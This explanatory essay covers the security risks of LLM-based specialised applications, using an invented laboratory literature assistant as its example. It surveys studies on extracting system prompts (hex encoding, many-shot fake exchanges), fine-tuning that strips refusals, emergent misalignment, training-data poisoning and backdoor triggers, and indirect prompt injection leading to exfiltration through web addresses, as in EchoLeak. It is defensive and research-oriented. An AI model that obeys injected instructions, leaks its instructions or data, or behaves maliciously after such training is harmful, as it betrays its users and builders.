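# Security risks of specialised applications built on general-purpose language models

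## How a specialised application is built on a general model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous body of writing until it can plausibly continue almost any text, then trains it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The models behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are general-purpose, so the same model can draft a contract, explain a blood test or repair a spreadsheet formula. A *specialised application* is a product or research tool that adapts such a model, called its *base model*, to one field or task. The builder does most of this adapting outside the model, by adding instructions, documents and connections to other software, and sometimes also gives the model a little extra training. The result can serve as a tax adviser, a coding tutor or a librarian.

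Those additions also enlarge the system's *attack surface*, the computer security term for all the points at which an outsider can feed something in or take something out. A model behind a plain chat window has a fairly small attack surface, and how much larger it becomes in a specialised application depends on the application's parts.

### The parts

In this invented example, a biomedical laboratory of fifteen people studies inherited heart muscle disease. One of its doctoral students, who programs a little, has built a literature assistant that answers questions about published research and gives citations.

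The laboratory rents access to its base model from a company, pays by the amount of text that goes in and comes out, and never sees the model's internals. The company can therefore change the model that an application depends on, which builders easily overlook. In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, GPT-5 and three other models from ChatGPT, according to its *Creating and editing GPTs*. Customised versions of ChatGPT that relied on a withdrawn model switch automatically to a similar current one, according to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*. An application can therefore behave differently even though its builder has changed nothing.

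The *system prompt* contains the builder's standing instructions, which the application places before the user's text in every request. In a one-page system prompt, the student asks the model to answer only from the supplied passages, cite a source for each claim, and give no treatment advice.

A base model's training data ends at some date and doesn't include the laboratory's own protocols. *Retrieval* provides the missing information by using software to look up passages in a document collection and add them to the model's input before the model answers. The application's collection holds 4,000 published papers and about 200 internal documents.

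Tools let the application act as well as write. The literature assistant has one tool that searches PubMed, the public index of biomedical papers, another that fetches web pages, and a third that writes entries in the laboratory's shared notebook. The assistant is an *agent*, an application in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools, step by step. The student programmed the notebook tool herself, but the PubMed search comes from an *MCP server* that a stranger wrote and she found in a directory. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to a model through the Model Context Protocol, a common interface that the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024. She also downloaded an *agent skill*, a package of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. Hers covers the layout of evidence tables.

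*Fine-tuning* is further training of the base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. Many applications don't use it. The laboratory has done a little fine-tuning, on 600 questions answered by its senior members, mainly so that the model follows its house style of citation. Fine-tuning changes the numbers inside the model, whereas instructions, passages and tools change only what the model receives.

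The rest of the application is ordinary software: the web page, the login, the database of passages, the log, and the code that connects all the parts. Shared frameworks such as BioChatter, an open-source library for biomedical research tools, supply much of this software ready-made. This is the part of the application most like other programs on the internet, and it shares their weaknesses.

### One request from start to finish

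A postdoctoral researcher types a question. Has anyone tested a certain drug on heart-muscle cells grown from patients' own stem cells?

The web server checks her login and passes the question to the retrieval code. When the student set up the collection, that code split every document into passages of a few hundred words and ran each one through an embedding model, a small model that turns a text into a vector, which is a list of several hundred numbers. Texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The code now turns the question into a vector too and compares it with the stored ones. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*, *q·p* / (|*q*| |*p*|), which is close to 1 when the two deal with the same subject. The code selects the eight passages with the highest scores, but the score doesn't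 measure whether a passage is true, up to date or written in good faith.

Next, the joining code combines everything into one long text, and a tokeniser splits that text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number in a fixed vocabulary. For this question, the model might receive 700 tokens of system prompt, 900 of tool descriptions, 4,000 of retrieved passages, 1,200 of earlier conversation and 25 for the question the researcher has just typed, a total of 6,825. If all eight passages come from published papers, people outside the laboratory wrote well over half of the input.

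The model receives the system prompt, the user's messages and any documents as a single sequence of tokens. Special tokens mark where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and model developers train their models to give the builder's instructions more weight than a passage from a PDF. But this training produces only a tendency, and the markers are themselves tokens in the same sequence. Because a language model has only one input, it lacks a protection available to a database program, which can accept a command through one input and the data for it through another, so that it never executes the data.

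The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the sequence so far: P(next token | all tokens so far). The software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the end of the sequence, and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. The builder, the documents and the tools can therefore influence the reply only through the tokens they add to the sequence or through earlier fine-tuning, which shifts the probabilities.

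Tools work by the same procedure. The model cannot search PubMed itself, but it can write a short piece of structured text with the name of the search tool and some search words. The joining code recognises this text, stops the reply, and sends the search to the MCP server. The server returns ten abstracts, and the code appends them to the sequence, adding about 3,000 tokens from outside. The model continues from there and may next call for a web page or a notebook entry. Eventually the researcher sees an answer with four citations, and a copy is stored in the log.

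### A real configuration

The best-studied specialised applications are *custom GPTs*, versions of ChatGPT that outside builders configure for their own purposes. OpenAI introduced them in November 2023 and later opened a store for them. *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues, 2025) describes five components of a custom GPT, each with a rough counterpart in the literature assistant.

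| Component | What the builder supplies | In the literature assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Role, tone, rules and limits, in everyday language | System prompt |
| Knowledge | Up to 20 files of up to 512 MB each | Retrieval collection |
| Conversation starters | Sample questions for the user to click on | Examples on the start page |
| Capabilities | Switches for web search, image generation, a shared editing space and the running of code | Web-page tool |
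| Actions | A description of an outside service, how to call it, and how to log in | PubMed and notebook tools |

OpenAI has since added apps, which connect to services the user has linked, and a GPT can use either apps or actions. Fine-tuning is not on the list. OpenAI also provides the base model and nearly all the ordinary software, so the builder has little left to do.

The components a builder fills in are different from the routes by which data travels. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Threat Modeling of LLM Applications*, count five such routes: conversation, files, the network, program commands, and authentication, by which the GPT reads or changes the user's accounts elsewhere. One component can open several routes. A builder who uploads a handbook as knowledge probably thinks of it only as input, but users can download the file if she has also switched on the code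 interpreter, which runs programs.

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs and replacing them with plugins. Holders of personal ChatGPT accounts can no longer create or publish new GPTs, and OpenAI ended creation for most Enterprise workspaces on 26 October 2026. Existing GPTs will work until 11 December 2026, or until 11 February 2027 for workspaces under the US government's FedRAMP cloud rules and for customers with an approved deferral. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* defines a plugin as a package that can contain skills, an MCP server or both. Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati. Ecco cosa cambia* (2026) reports that a migrated GPT's instructions become a skill, but builders often have to recreate its actions through supported connectors or MCP servers. The plugin may also behave differently from the original GPT, and OpenAI advises users to try it on their usual tasks first,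 according to Gestión's *OpenAI eliminará los ChatGPT personalizados desde el 11 de diciembre*.

The same parts remain under new names, so findings about custom GPTs still apply after the product ends. A custom GPT kept its instructions, files and connections together, whereas plugins let many workflows share the same component. Info Data gives the example of a hundred GPTs that use one customer database and no longer need a hundred copies of the connection. This saves work, but a flaw in the shared connection affects all hundred.

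### Why there are so many

A base model takes a large company to train but only an afternoon to configure. A builder of a custom GPT could describe the assistant they wanted in a chat and let ChatGPT draft the configuration, and OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes the same method for plugins. Publishing a plugin is nearly as easy. The developer uploads it as a ZIP file, fixes whatever the automated checks flag, and submits it for review.

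Counts of custom GPTs vary widely by source. *Opening A Pandora's Box* (Tao, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) put the number of public custom GPTs above 30,000 before the official store opened. A crawl of the store on 19 March 2024 found 349,000. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (Su, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) recorded that, nine days later, the largest third-party directory advertised 798,000 and OpenAI claimed more than three million. Su and colleagues suspect that private GPTs, which outsiders cannot search for, explain the gap. Directory totals can also be inflated, and one directory announced 507,000 on its front page but listed 323,000.

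Growth was fastest at the start. Ogundoyin and colleagues sampled about 5% of the March 2024 crawl and found that nearly 9,000 of some 16,700 GPTs dated from the first month. Creation slowed after 19 January 2024, perhaps because the market was full and builders could not earn money from it. When they later rechecked the store, 1,813 GPTs in the sample had become inaccessible, but the number of recorded conversations had risen from 2.5 million to 18 million. There is no public count of comparable quality for the years since, and the total can only fall now that GPTs are being retired.

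Builders have moved to MCP servers. Nordic APIs estimates that there were around 100 when the protocol appeared and cites a directory listing 16,670 in September 2025, the month in which Model Context Protocol (2025) opened an official registry in preview. Dominion Observatory's *The State of MCP* (2026) gives the newest figure, 22,561 servers on 4 June 2026, after removing duplicates across the major registries. The publisher is little known, so the figure deserves some caution. For the official registry alone, gentic.news reports 9,652 servers on 24 May 2026, while Digital Applied's *MCP Server Ecosystem Tracker* (2026) reports about 2,000 on 25 May. Either at least one of these counts is wrong or they measure different things. A total in the low tens of thousands still seems a safe estimate. Dominion Observatory also found that about 36% of servers were poorly categorised or not categorised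 at all, so builders often have little information when choosing one from a directory.

Agent skills are harder to count because a skill is a folder of text that can sit inside a plugin, in a company's workspace or on one person's computer. OpenAI lets administrators export its public plugin catalogue, including the skills in it, but the export leaves out anything made in their own workspace. Any total from public directories is therefore a lower limit.

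### Failures with and without an attacker

Suppose the literature assistant reports that the drug worked at a tenth of the dose the experimenters used. The model may have confused two passages, or an attacker may have placed a document with the wrong dose where the retrieval code would find it. The researcher sees the same sentence in both cases. The first case is a *reliability failure*, which can happen without an attacker, while the second is a *security failure* because someone caused it.

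Reliability failures and security failures call for different tests. Reliability failures occur at some rate on ordinary questions, and a laboratory can estimate that rate from a few hundred questions and decide whether it is acceptable. Security failures have no natural rate. If one input in ten thousand makes the application misbehave, ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but an attacker who finds that input can use it every time. A good score on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of security. Reliability failures can also make attacks harder to notice, since people who are used to occasional mistakes are likely to take an attack for another mistake.

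Tao and colleagues classify attacks involving custom GPTs by whether the GPT (or its builder), the user, or both are malicious. A malicious builder can offer a GPT that corrects tax forms but quietly alters the social security number and sends the data elsewhere. A malicious user can try to extract the system prompt of an honest GPT, or imitate a website that the GPT visits to catch other users. When both are malicious, they can use the GPT to distribute malware or forbidden advice. The study identifies 26 ways to attack and confirms 19 of them at least partly in practice. Ogundoyin and colleagues tested the narrower case of a user who can only type prompts, and judged over 95% of custom GPTs inadequately protected.

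Two more attackers should be considered separately. One is anyone who writes a paper, web page or file that the application will later read. This person needs no account and no contact with the laboratory.

The other is the supplier of a component. *Large Language Model Supply Chain* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) models the supply chain as a network of computing resources, tools, datasets, models and applications, linked by their dependencies. An application can inherit flaws from its base model, and the model from its training data. A supplier can also turn malicious or be hacked long after the builder chose the component, and little may stop a harmful update. According to OpenAI's instructions for plugin developers, the directory automatically picks up changes to a public plugin's MCP server and releases eligible updates after automated checks, without a new upload from the developer.

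How much each attacker matters depends on the application. Users of a stranger's custom GPT in a public store have good reason to worry about the builder. In the laboratory, the builder is a doctoral student and the users are fifteen colleagues with passwords, so an attack is more likely to come through the 4,000 tokens of other people's writing that accompany a 25-token question, or through the PubMed server that the student found in a directory.

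## What customisation changes in the base model

The literature assistant starts from a model that already has safeguards. Its developer trained it to decline certain requests, such as directions for making a bomb, and to follow a builder's instructions when a user contradicts them. Many developers also run separate filters over the model's input and output. A system prompt and uploaded files don't change the model, but they can still make it less likely to refuse. Training only gives the model a high probability of starting its reply with a refusal, and that probability depends on everything in the input, including a page of instructions the builder wrote for other purposes.

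### Seven tests on custom GPTs

Ogundoyin and colleagues, at Macquarie University, tried to measure how much protection remains after customisation. Their 5% sample of the store crawl contained 14,904 custom GPTs that they could still reach. A script sent these GPTs a fixed prompt for each of seven attacks. The researchers scored a reply 1 if it was one the attack was meant to produce and 0 otherwise, but published no rule for partial answers. They then sent the same prompts to eight OpenAI models without customisation.

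| Test | What the prompt tried to obtain | Custom GPTs that failed | Uncustomised models that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roleplay | Dangerous instructions, wrapped in a story | 96.51% | 4 of 8 |
| System prompt leakage | The builder's instructions | 92.90% | 0 of 8 |
| Phishing | A fraudulent email in a bank's name | 91.22% | 0 of 8 |
| Social engineering | A message luring an employee to a false login page | 80.08% | 0 of 8 |
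| Malware | Code that records keystrokes, wrapped in a story | 69.47% | 2 of 8 |
| Reverse psychology | Forbidden information, under the pretence of avoiding it | 51.38% | 4 of 8 |
| "Do Everything Now" | A persona that ignores all rules | 5.98% | 1 of 8 |

The paper reports system prompt leakage as 92.20% in the abstract and 92.90% in the body, and its counts by category support the second figure. Those counts cover only 4,648 of the 14,904 GPTs in the sample. Apparently, the authors tested every GPT in the store's seven named categories but only 200 each from "Other" and "None", which together made up most of the sample. Testing 4,648 GPTs is enough to estimate a percentage, but half of the 400 from "Other" and "None" came from the top of the popularity ranking and a quarter from the bottom, so they do not represent the roughly 10,000 GPTs left out.

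The paper claims that over 95% of GPTs "lack adequate security protections" but doesn't define "adequate". In the seven named categories, 20 GPTs (0.47%) resisted all seven attacks and 55 (1.29%) resisted six, while 31.36% failed six tests and 2.47% failed all seven. The paper's introduction wrongly gives 31.36% as the share that failed all seven. If adequate protection means resisting at least six of these seven prompts, about 98% of the GPTs lacked it and the claim holds. That standard is demanding, though, because three of the prompts each worked on more than 90% of GPTs.

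### Base model or builder?

Ogundoyin and colleagues asked the most and least resistant GPTs which model they ran on, to find out whether the base model explained the results. Every GPT that answered, in both groups, named GPT-4 or GPT-4-turbo, and they concluded that the builder's work explains the difference in resistance. But a model's statement about itself is poor evidence. A contributor to the OpenAI forum thread *What models are my custom GPTs using?* pointed out that the model often answers wrongly and that a builder's instructions can tell it to name any model.

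The GPTs probably all ran on GPT-4o. According to 9to5Mac's *You can now create custom GPTs with any OpenAI model*, builders could use no other model until OpenAI widened the choice. The Macquarie group collected its popularity data in February 2025, and TestingCatalog's *OpenAI prepares model selection feature for custom GPTs and Codex upgrade* reported that the new model selector was still inactive that June. If the GPTs did all run on the same model, the differences in their behaviour give the group's conclusion some separate support.

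It also makes GPT-4o the right model to compare them with. On its own, GPT-4o failed the roleplay test and passed the other six. The base model is therefore enough to explain the 96.51% failure rate for roleplay. System prompt leakage is almost by definition a result of customisation, since an uncustomised model has no builder's instructions to reveal. Phishing, social engineering, malware and reverse psychology are the interesting cases, because GPT-4o passed all four tests and more than half of the custom GPTs failed each one.

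This looks like strong evidence that builders' instructions weaken refusals, but I would not lean on it too heavily, and neither should a builder.

The table records a single yes or no for each uncustomised model, so a model that complies half the time would be recorded as refusing about half the time. Even among Lifestyle GPTs, whose instructions presumably have little to do with banking, 87% wrote the phishing email. A cause common to all custom GPTs seems a likelier explanation for this than thousands of separate mistakes by builders. For malware, by contrast, compliance ranged from 39% among image generators to 88% among programming assistants, so the purpose of the GPT appears to matter. Separating the two causes would require repeating each prompt many times on the same model version, with and without the builder's instructions.

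In all seven tests the attacker is the user. None of the tests examined whether custom GPTs endanger their honest users, so the study does not show that 95% of them do. Someone who gets a recipe assistant to write a phishing email harms the people who receive it, not the other people who use the assistant for recipes, and could probably have produced the email some other way. Leaked instructions mainly hurt the builder, whose work others can copy. The study does give a store's operator good reason to worry about misuse.

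### Why a system prompt cannot keep a secret

Some builders put trade secrets, passwords or access rules in the system prompt, where users may be able to extract them. The model has to read the prompt to follow it, and it can repeat, translate or summarise anything it reads. A request for confidentiality is only more text in the prompt. It makes disclosure less likely, but an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, the chance of at least one success is 63% after a hundred attempts and 95% after three hundred. An output filter can catch a word-for-word copy, but a translation or a summary in instalments is much harder to recognise.

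Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested what an ordinary user of the store can extract. They first asked the top-ranked GPTs in each category, 96 in all, for their instructions, which worked on 80.2%. They then tried twelve more elaborate methods on the remaining 19. Well-known tricks, such as asking the GPT to adopt a persona without rules, failed every time. Encoding the request as hexadecimal numbers worked on 63.2% of the 19, and placing the request after a long series of invented exchanges worked on 84.2%. In total, the methods extracted instructions from at least 93 of the 96 GPTs.

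Tools and files had even less protection. The researchers asked for details of three built-in tools, 40 custom tools and 24 knowledge files, and obtained all of them. A model can invent a plausible system prompt, so they also checked that the leaked text was genuine. They rebuilt some of the GPTs from what they had extracted, attacked the copies, and found that the output matched the instructions they had put in. The check also shows how easily a competitor could clone a GPT.

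Wu and colleagues then tested whether a user could make GPTs misuse their tools, for example by generating a violent image or listing the system's root folder. Requests typed directly by the user succeeded in 40.5% of cases. The same requests succeeded in 92.2% of cases when the GPT read them from a connected application and 95.4% when it read them from an uploaded file, which suggests that safeguards are weaker against prompt injection through outside content. However, a case counted as a success if any of three attempts worked, and the user told the GPT to follow the text it found. The rates therefore don't show how often an unsuspecting user would be harmed, and the actions themselves posed little risk.

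Adding a paragraph of defensive instructions to the rebuilt GPTs cut leakage of the system prompt from 96.3% to zero, leakage of custom components to an average of 14.8%, and tool misuse by an average of 83 percentage points. Judging by the percentages, the leakage test covered only about 27 copies, so a true rate of one in ten would still be compatible with the zero. More importantly, the authors tested the defence against attacks they already knew, some of which the defensive text named. An attacker who has read the defence can look for a way around it. The authors call it a proof of concept and leave measuring any loss of usefulness to later work.

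Moving to plugins does not make instructions any more secret. enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) reports that creators can download a migrated plugin as a ZIP file and share it, and migration can carry over both instructions and files. Anyone who receives the ZIP file can presumably read the instructions as ordinary text. The timing of the migration also matters. According to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*, the original GPT stays in use until retirement but becomes read-only after migration, so a builder who discovers a weakness in its instructions during that period can no longer edit them.

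The system prompt should not contain anything that would do damage if published. Ogundoyin and colleagues recommend storing sensitive data elsewhere and fetching it through a secured connection. This only works if the ordinary software checks the user's rights before it passes anything to the model. The laboratory's system prompt contains nothing embarrassing, but the student should assume that anyone who can chat with the assistant can read the 200 internal documents.

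### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can remove safeguards even when nobody intends it. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, using GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2, both since superseded. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than 20 cents, removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. They also fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a dataset of harmless instructions and answers. After one pass through it, the share of harmful requests fulfilled rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2.

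*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, a later conference paper (2025) by some of the same researchers, offers an explanation. Qi, Panda and colleagues compared models before and after safety training and found that the training had mainly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. A model that begins with a refusal continues to refuse, but if it begins with "Here is", it tends to go on helping. Most fine-tuning data consists of helpful answers, so it pushes those first tokens towards compliance. The laboratory's 600 examples all answer the question, so they might do the same.

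The content of the fine-tuning examples can also affect a model's behaviour outside the task it is trained on. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. The resulting model gave malicious or deceptive replies to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code. The researchers chose these questions to bring out the behaviour, so the figure doesn't estimate how often it would occur in everyday use. The model had apparently learned something more general than bad programming. The stated reason for the code mattered, because the effect disappeared when the researchers changed the requests so that the user asked for insecure code for a class.

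Several methods preserve at least part of the safeguards. Qi, Panda and colleagues added a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first tokens of a response, and their models kept far more of their refusals while still learning the new task. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples could largely reverse the damage Betley and colleagues described. Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Vectors*, identified patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as malice, and used them to flag risky examples before training. This method requires access to the model's internals, which the laboratory doesn't have.

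Screening the training data can also miss attacks. Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs*, built attacks from examples that each look harmless, so a provider that inspects them one at a time finds nothing to reject. Whatever the method, a builder therefore needs to test the finished model. In an afternoon, the student could send the same set of forbidden requests to the model before and after fine-tuning and compare the refusals. This test is useful even though her fifteen colleagues are unlikely to ask for bomb recipes, because the training that makes a model refuse such requests may also help it resist instructions hidden in a document.

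### Poisoned training data

The fine-tuning examples above came from the builder, but an outsider can also tamper with training data. The base model's data is the most exposed because much of it comes from public web pages. A builder can delete a false document planted in a retrieval collection, but can't undo the effects of tampered training data as easily.

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, simulated a data-poisoning attack on The Pile, a widely used public training collection. They had a language model write false medical articles, mixed these into the data, and trained models from scratch. Clinicians then judged the output without knowing which model had produced it. For a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens,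 or 0.001%, with vaccine misinformation. This took about 2,000 articles, which cost five dollars to generate, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. The poisoned models still did as well as clean ones on standard medical tests, and Chaturvedi, Bergerson and Mallick (2026), in *Toward Reliable, Safe, and Secure LLMs for Scientific Applications*, conclude that conventional benchmarks do not detect this kind of damage.

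Alber and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need 40,000 articles to poison a larger model trained on 2 trillion tokens, assuming that the poisoned *share* of the data must stay the same. Souly, Rando and colleagues (October 2025) tested that kind of assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters and gave the larger ones proportionally more data. They used poisoned documents to give each model a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular phrase. In this case, the phrase made the model produce gibberish. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest model had seen more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, 250 documents made up about 0.00016% of the training tokens.

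The two results concern different attacks. A few hundred examples can teach the model what follows a trigger phrase that appears nowhere else in the data, because nothing contradicts them. A false statement about vaccines contradicts thousands of true ones, and the number of documents needed to outweigh them may well grow with the data. Souly and colleagues did not test that. They also tested models only up to 13 billion parameters, well below the size of the largest commercial models, and chose a behaviour that is simple to teach and does little harm. In both studies the researchers added the poisoned data directly to the training set, whereas a real attacker has to get it past a developer's selection and filtering.

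For a builder who fine-tunes, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data, which a small team is less likely to filter professionally. An attacker may not need to alter the data. Chaturvedi and colleagues describe an attack through a malicious adapter, a small file of fine-tuning changes that a builder downloads and applies to a model. They also found almost no benchmarks for poisoning or backdoors in scientific applications, so a laboratory has few ways to check a downloaded model. The student's best protection is probably that she knows who wrote her 600 examples.

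### Many applications, one set of errors

A flaw in a base model, whether poisoned or accidental, carries over to every application built on it. Of the eight uncustomised models in the Macquarie study, the four OpenAI reasoning models tested (o1, o1-Pro and two versions of o3-mini) failed only on reverse psychology, while the other four all failed on roleplay. Each test used one prompt, so this pattern only suggests that related models may share weaknesses. Still, an attacker whose prompt works on one application would have good reason to try it next on others with the same base model.

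Applications built on the same model also share any changes to it. The forum contributor quoted earlier recalls that OpenAI's switch from GPT-4-turbo to GPT-4o broke many GPTs overnight, though nobody seems to have counted them. OpenAI later announced in *Expanded Model Support for Custom GPTs* that users could choose the model for many custom GPTs, and someone replied that this enlarged the attack surface. The complaint is fair, because a builder's instructions then have to hold up on every available model, and an attacker can pick the weakest.

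Using a different company's model helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guessing among the three wrong options of a four-option question would produce 33% agreement. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but so did larger and more accurate models, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone, and also found that errors grow more alike as models improve. Newer models have since replaced those used in both studies, and multiple-choice questions are very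 different from a literature review.

Correlated errors make it less useful to check one assistant against another. If two assistants are each wrong on a fraction *p* of questions, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, both are wrong on *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*) of questions. If each errs 5% of the time and the errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.25% of questions. With an illustrative correlation of 0.5, that rises to 2.6%, and the second assistant is wrong in more than half the cases where the first is wrong. A researcher who wants to confirm a drug dose would therefore do better to open the cited paper than to ask a second chatbot.

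## Instructions hidden in outside content

The literature assistant receives text that a program has extracted from a cited paper's file. This text can include sentences that no human reader would notice on the page because they are in tiny type or in white letters on a white background. If one of them tells the model to praise the study, the model may do so. This is an example of *prompt injection*, in which text in a model's input makes it act against the intention of the application's builder or user.

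In a *direct* injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the chat, as in most attempts to extract system prompts described earlier. In an *indirect* injection, the text is in a paper, web page, email or database record, and the user is usually a victim. The US standards agency NIST also calls indirect injection "agent hijacking".

### Why a model follows instructions in a document

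A retrieved passage reaches the model in the same token sequence as the builder's instructions and the user's question. Training makes the model tend to favour the builder and the user, but doesn't guarantee that it will. Training also can't remove the passage's influence entirely, because the model needs the passage to answer the question.

Databases once had a similar problem. Programs send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and many early websites pasted whatever a visitor typed into the middle of an SQL command. In an attack known as SQL injection, a visitor could type a fragment of SQL that changed the command, and so read or delete everything. The remedy is a *parameterised query*, in which the program sends the command with an empty slot and the database works out the command's structure before the visitor's text goes into the slot. The text can then no longer change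 that structure. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, credits better defaults of this kind with making SQL injection rare on websites today. David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote it as a warning because he kept meeting security professionals who expected the same remedy to work for language models.

A language model has no command fixed before it reads the data, so instructions hidden in the data can change what it does. It is worth using software to stop a document from forging the special tokens that mark a user's turn, but an attacker can still write the instruction in plain English.

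Training a model to ignore every instruction in a document wouldn't work. A laboratory protocol consists almost entirely of instructions, and a researcher who asks for a checklist based on one wants the model to use them. Whether a sentence counts as data or a command depends on what the user wanted, and an attacker can write a sentence that plausibly fits the request.

David C therefore prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that has more rights than the attacker and uses them on the attacker's behalf. He thinks builders can reduce the risk but may never remove it. OpenAI conceded much the same in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

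### Attackers outside the conversation

Early researchers of prompt injection assumed that the attacker was the person typing. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in content the application reads, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, code-completion tools and applications built for the study. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser, and it followed instructions on that page even when they were invisible to the user.

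They also listed ways to deliver such text. An attacker can publish it on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, email it to someone whose assistant reads the inbox, or get a user to copy and paste it. A short injection can contain an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, add hiding places relevant to medical files, including metadata, zero-width characters and images. A downloaded skill can also contain injected instructions.

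Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Applications*, studied attackers who come between a user and a model when neither is malicious. An insider, such as a dishonest developer or someone who has broken into the application, can rewrite the user's question before it reaches the model or manipulate the answer before it reaches the user. An outsider can only tamper with the database that the application takes its facts from.

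The researchers tested a shopping chatbot with 50 questions asking it to compare two products. Without an attack, human judges found the bias the attacker wanted in 2% of answers from GPT-3.5 and none from GPT-4. When the insider altered the user's question, the share rose to 62% for GPT-3.5 and 99% for GPT-4. Altering the system prompt raised it to 97% and 100%. The outsider's attacks were nearly as effective in a separate test that aimed to produce toxic content, succeeding 78% to 100% of the time. Both models are long obsolete, but in most of these comparisons the attacks worked more often on GPT-4, the more capable model, perhaps because it was better at following instructions, including the attacker's.

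Jiang and colleagues proposed digital signatures, which would let the user and the model detect messages altered in transit. Signatures work well against an insider who rewrites questions. They are less useful when a manuscript's author planted the instruction, because a signature would only confirm that the file is as the author wrote it.

### From a wrong summary to a data leak

Suppose a scientist posts a preprint of their weak study of heart-muscle cells with a hidden paragraph in it. The student adds it to the collection with fifty others. The hidden paragraph mentions the cells, the drug and the disease, so its vector resembles those of likely questions, and the retrieval code eventually selects it. The assistant then tells the postdoctoral researcher that this study is the most reliable in the field.

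With text alone, the attacker can only cause a wrong summary. To steal data, the attacker also needs something confidential in the same token sequence and a way to send it out. The literature assistant provides both. Its collection mixes the 4,000 papers with the 200 internal documents, so an unpublished result can end up in the same sequence as the hidden paragraph. The tool that fetches web pages also sends information, although the student thinks of it as a way to read. To fetch a page, it has to transmit the page's address, which can hold several hundred characters of text. If the hidden paragraph gets the model to request a page on the attacker's server with the unpublished result in the address, the attacker can read the result in the server's log. The search words sent to the PubMed server also leave the laboratory, but they go to the stranger who runs that server, not to the attacker.

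The software developer Simon Willison calls this combination of private data, untrusted content and a channel to the outside the "lethal trifecta". Removing any one of the three prevents the leak, and the laboratory can also intervene at other points.

| Stage of the attack | Where the laboratory can intervene | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The hidden paragraph enters the collection | Compare the extracted text with the visible page | Time for each document; visible instructions still get in |
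| It meets an internal document in one sequence | Keep papers and internal documents in separate sessions | Questions that need both |
| The model writes a request for the attacker's page | Use a base model trained to resist injection | Little, but it fails some of the time |
| The joining code sends the request | Allow only web addresses on a fixed list | Access to the rest of the web |

The fixed list is the most dependable of these measures for the money. Ordinary code enforces it, so it works whether or not the model follows the hidden paragraph. The student has to choose the list carefully, because a site where anyone can open an account and see who visited their pages could serve the attacker as well as a private server.

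EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, showed that this kind of leak can occur in a major product. Copilot answers questions about a company's emails, documents and chats. Researchers at Aim Security disclosed the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) in June 2025. Their attack began with an email to an employee, who didn't have to open it. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, retrieval added both the email and confidential material to the model's input. The email's instructions made the model add an image to its answer, with the confidential material in the image's address, and the browser sent that address out when it tried to load the image. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, also cites EchoLeak as data theft that needs no action by the user.

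Microsoft had defences at several of these stages. A classifier screened incoming text for injections, but the researchers evaded it by wording the email as advice to its human reader. Another filter removed outside links from answers but missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved addresses, but the researchers found an approved Microsoft service that would forward the request. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said no customers had been affected. EchoLeak therefore shows that such an attack was possible, but not how often attackers carry one out.

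### Hidden text in manuscripts under review

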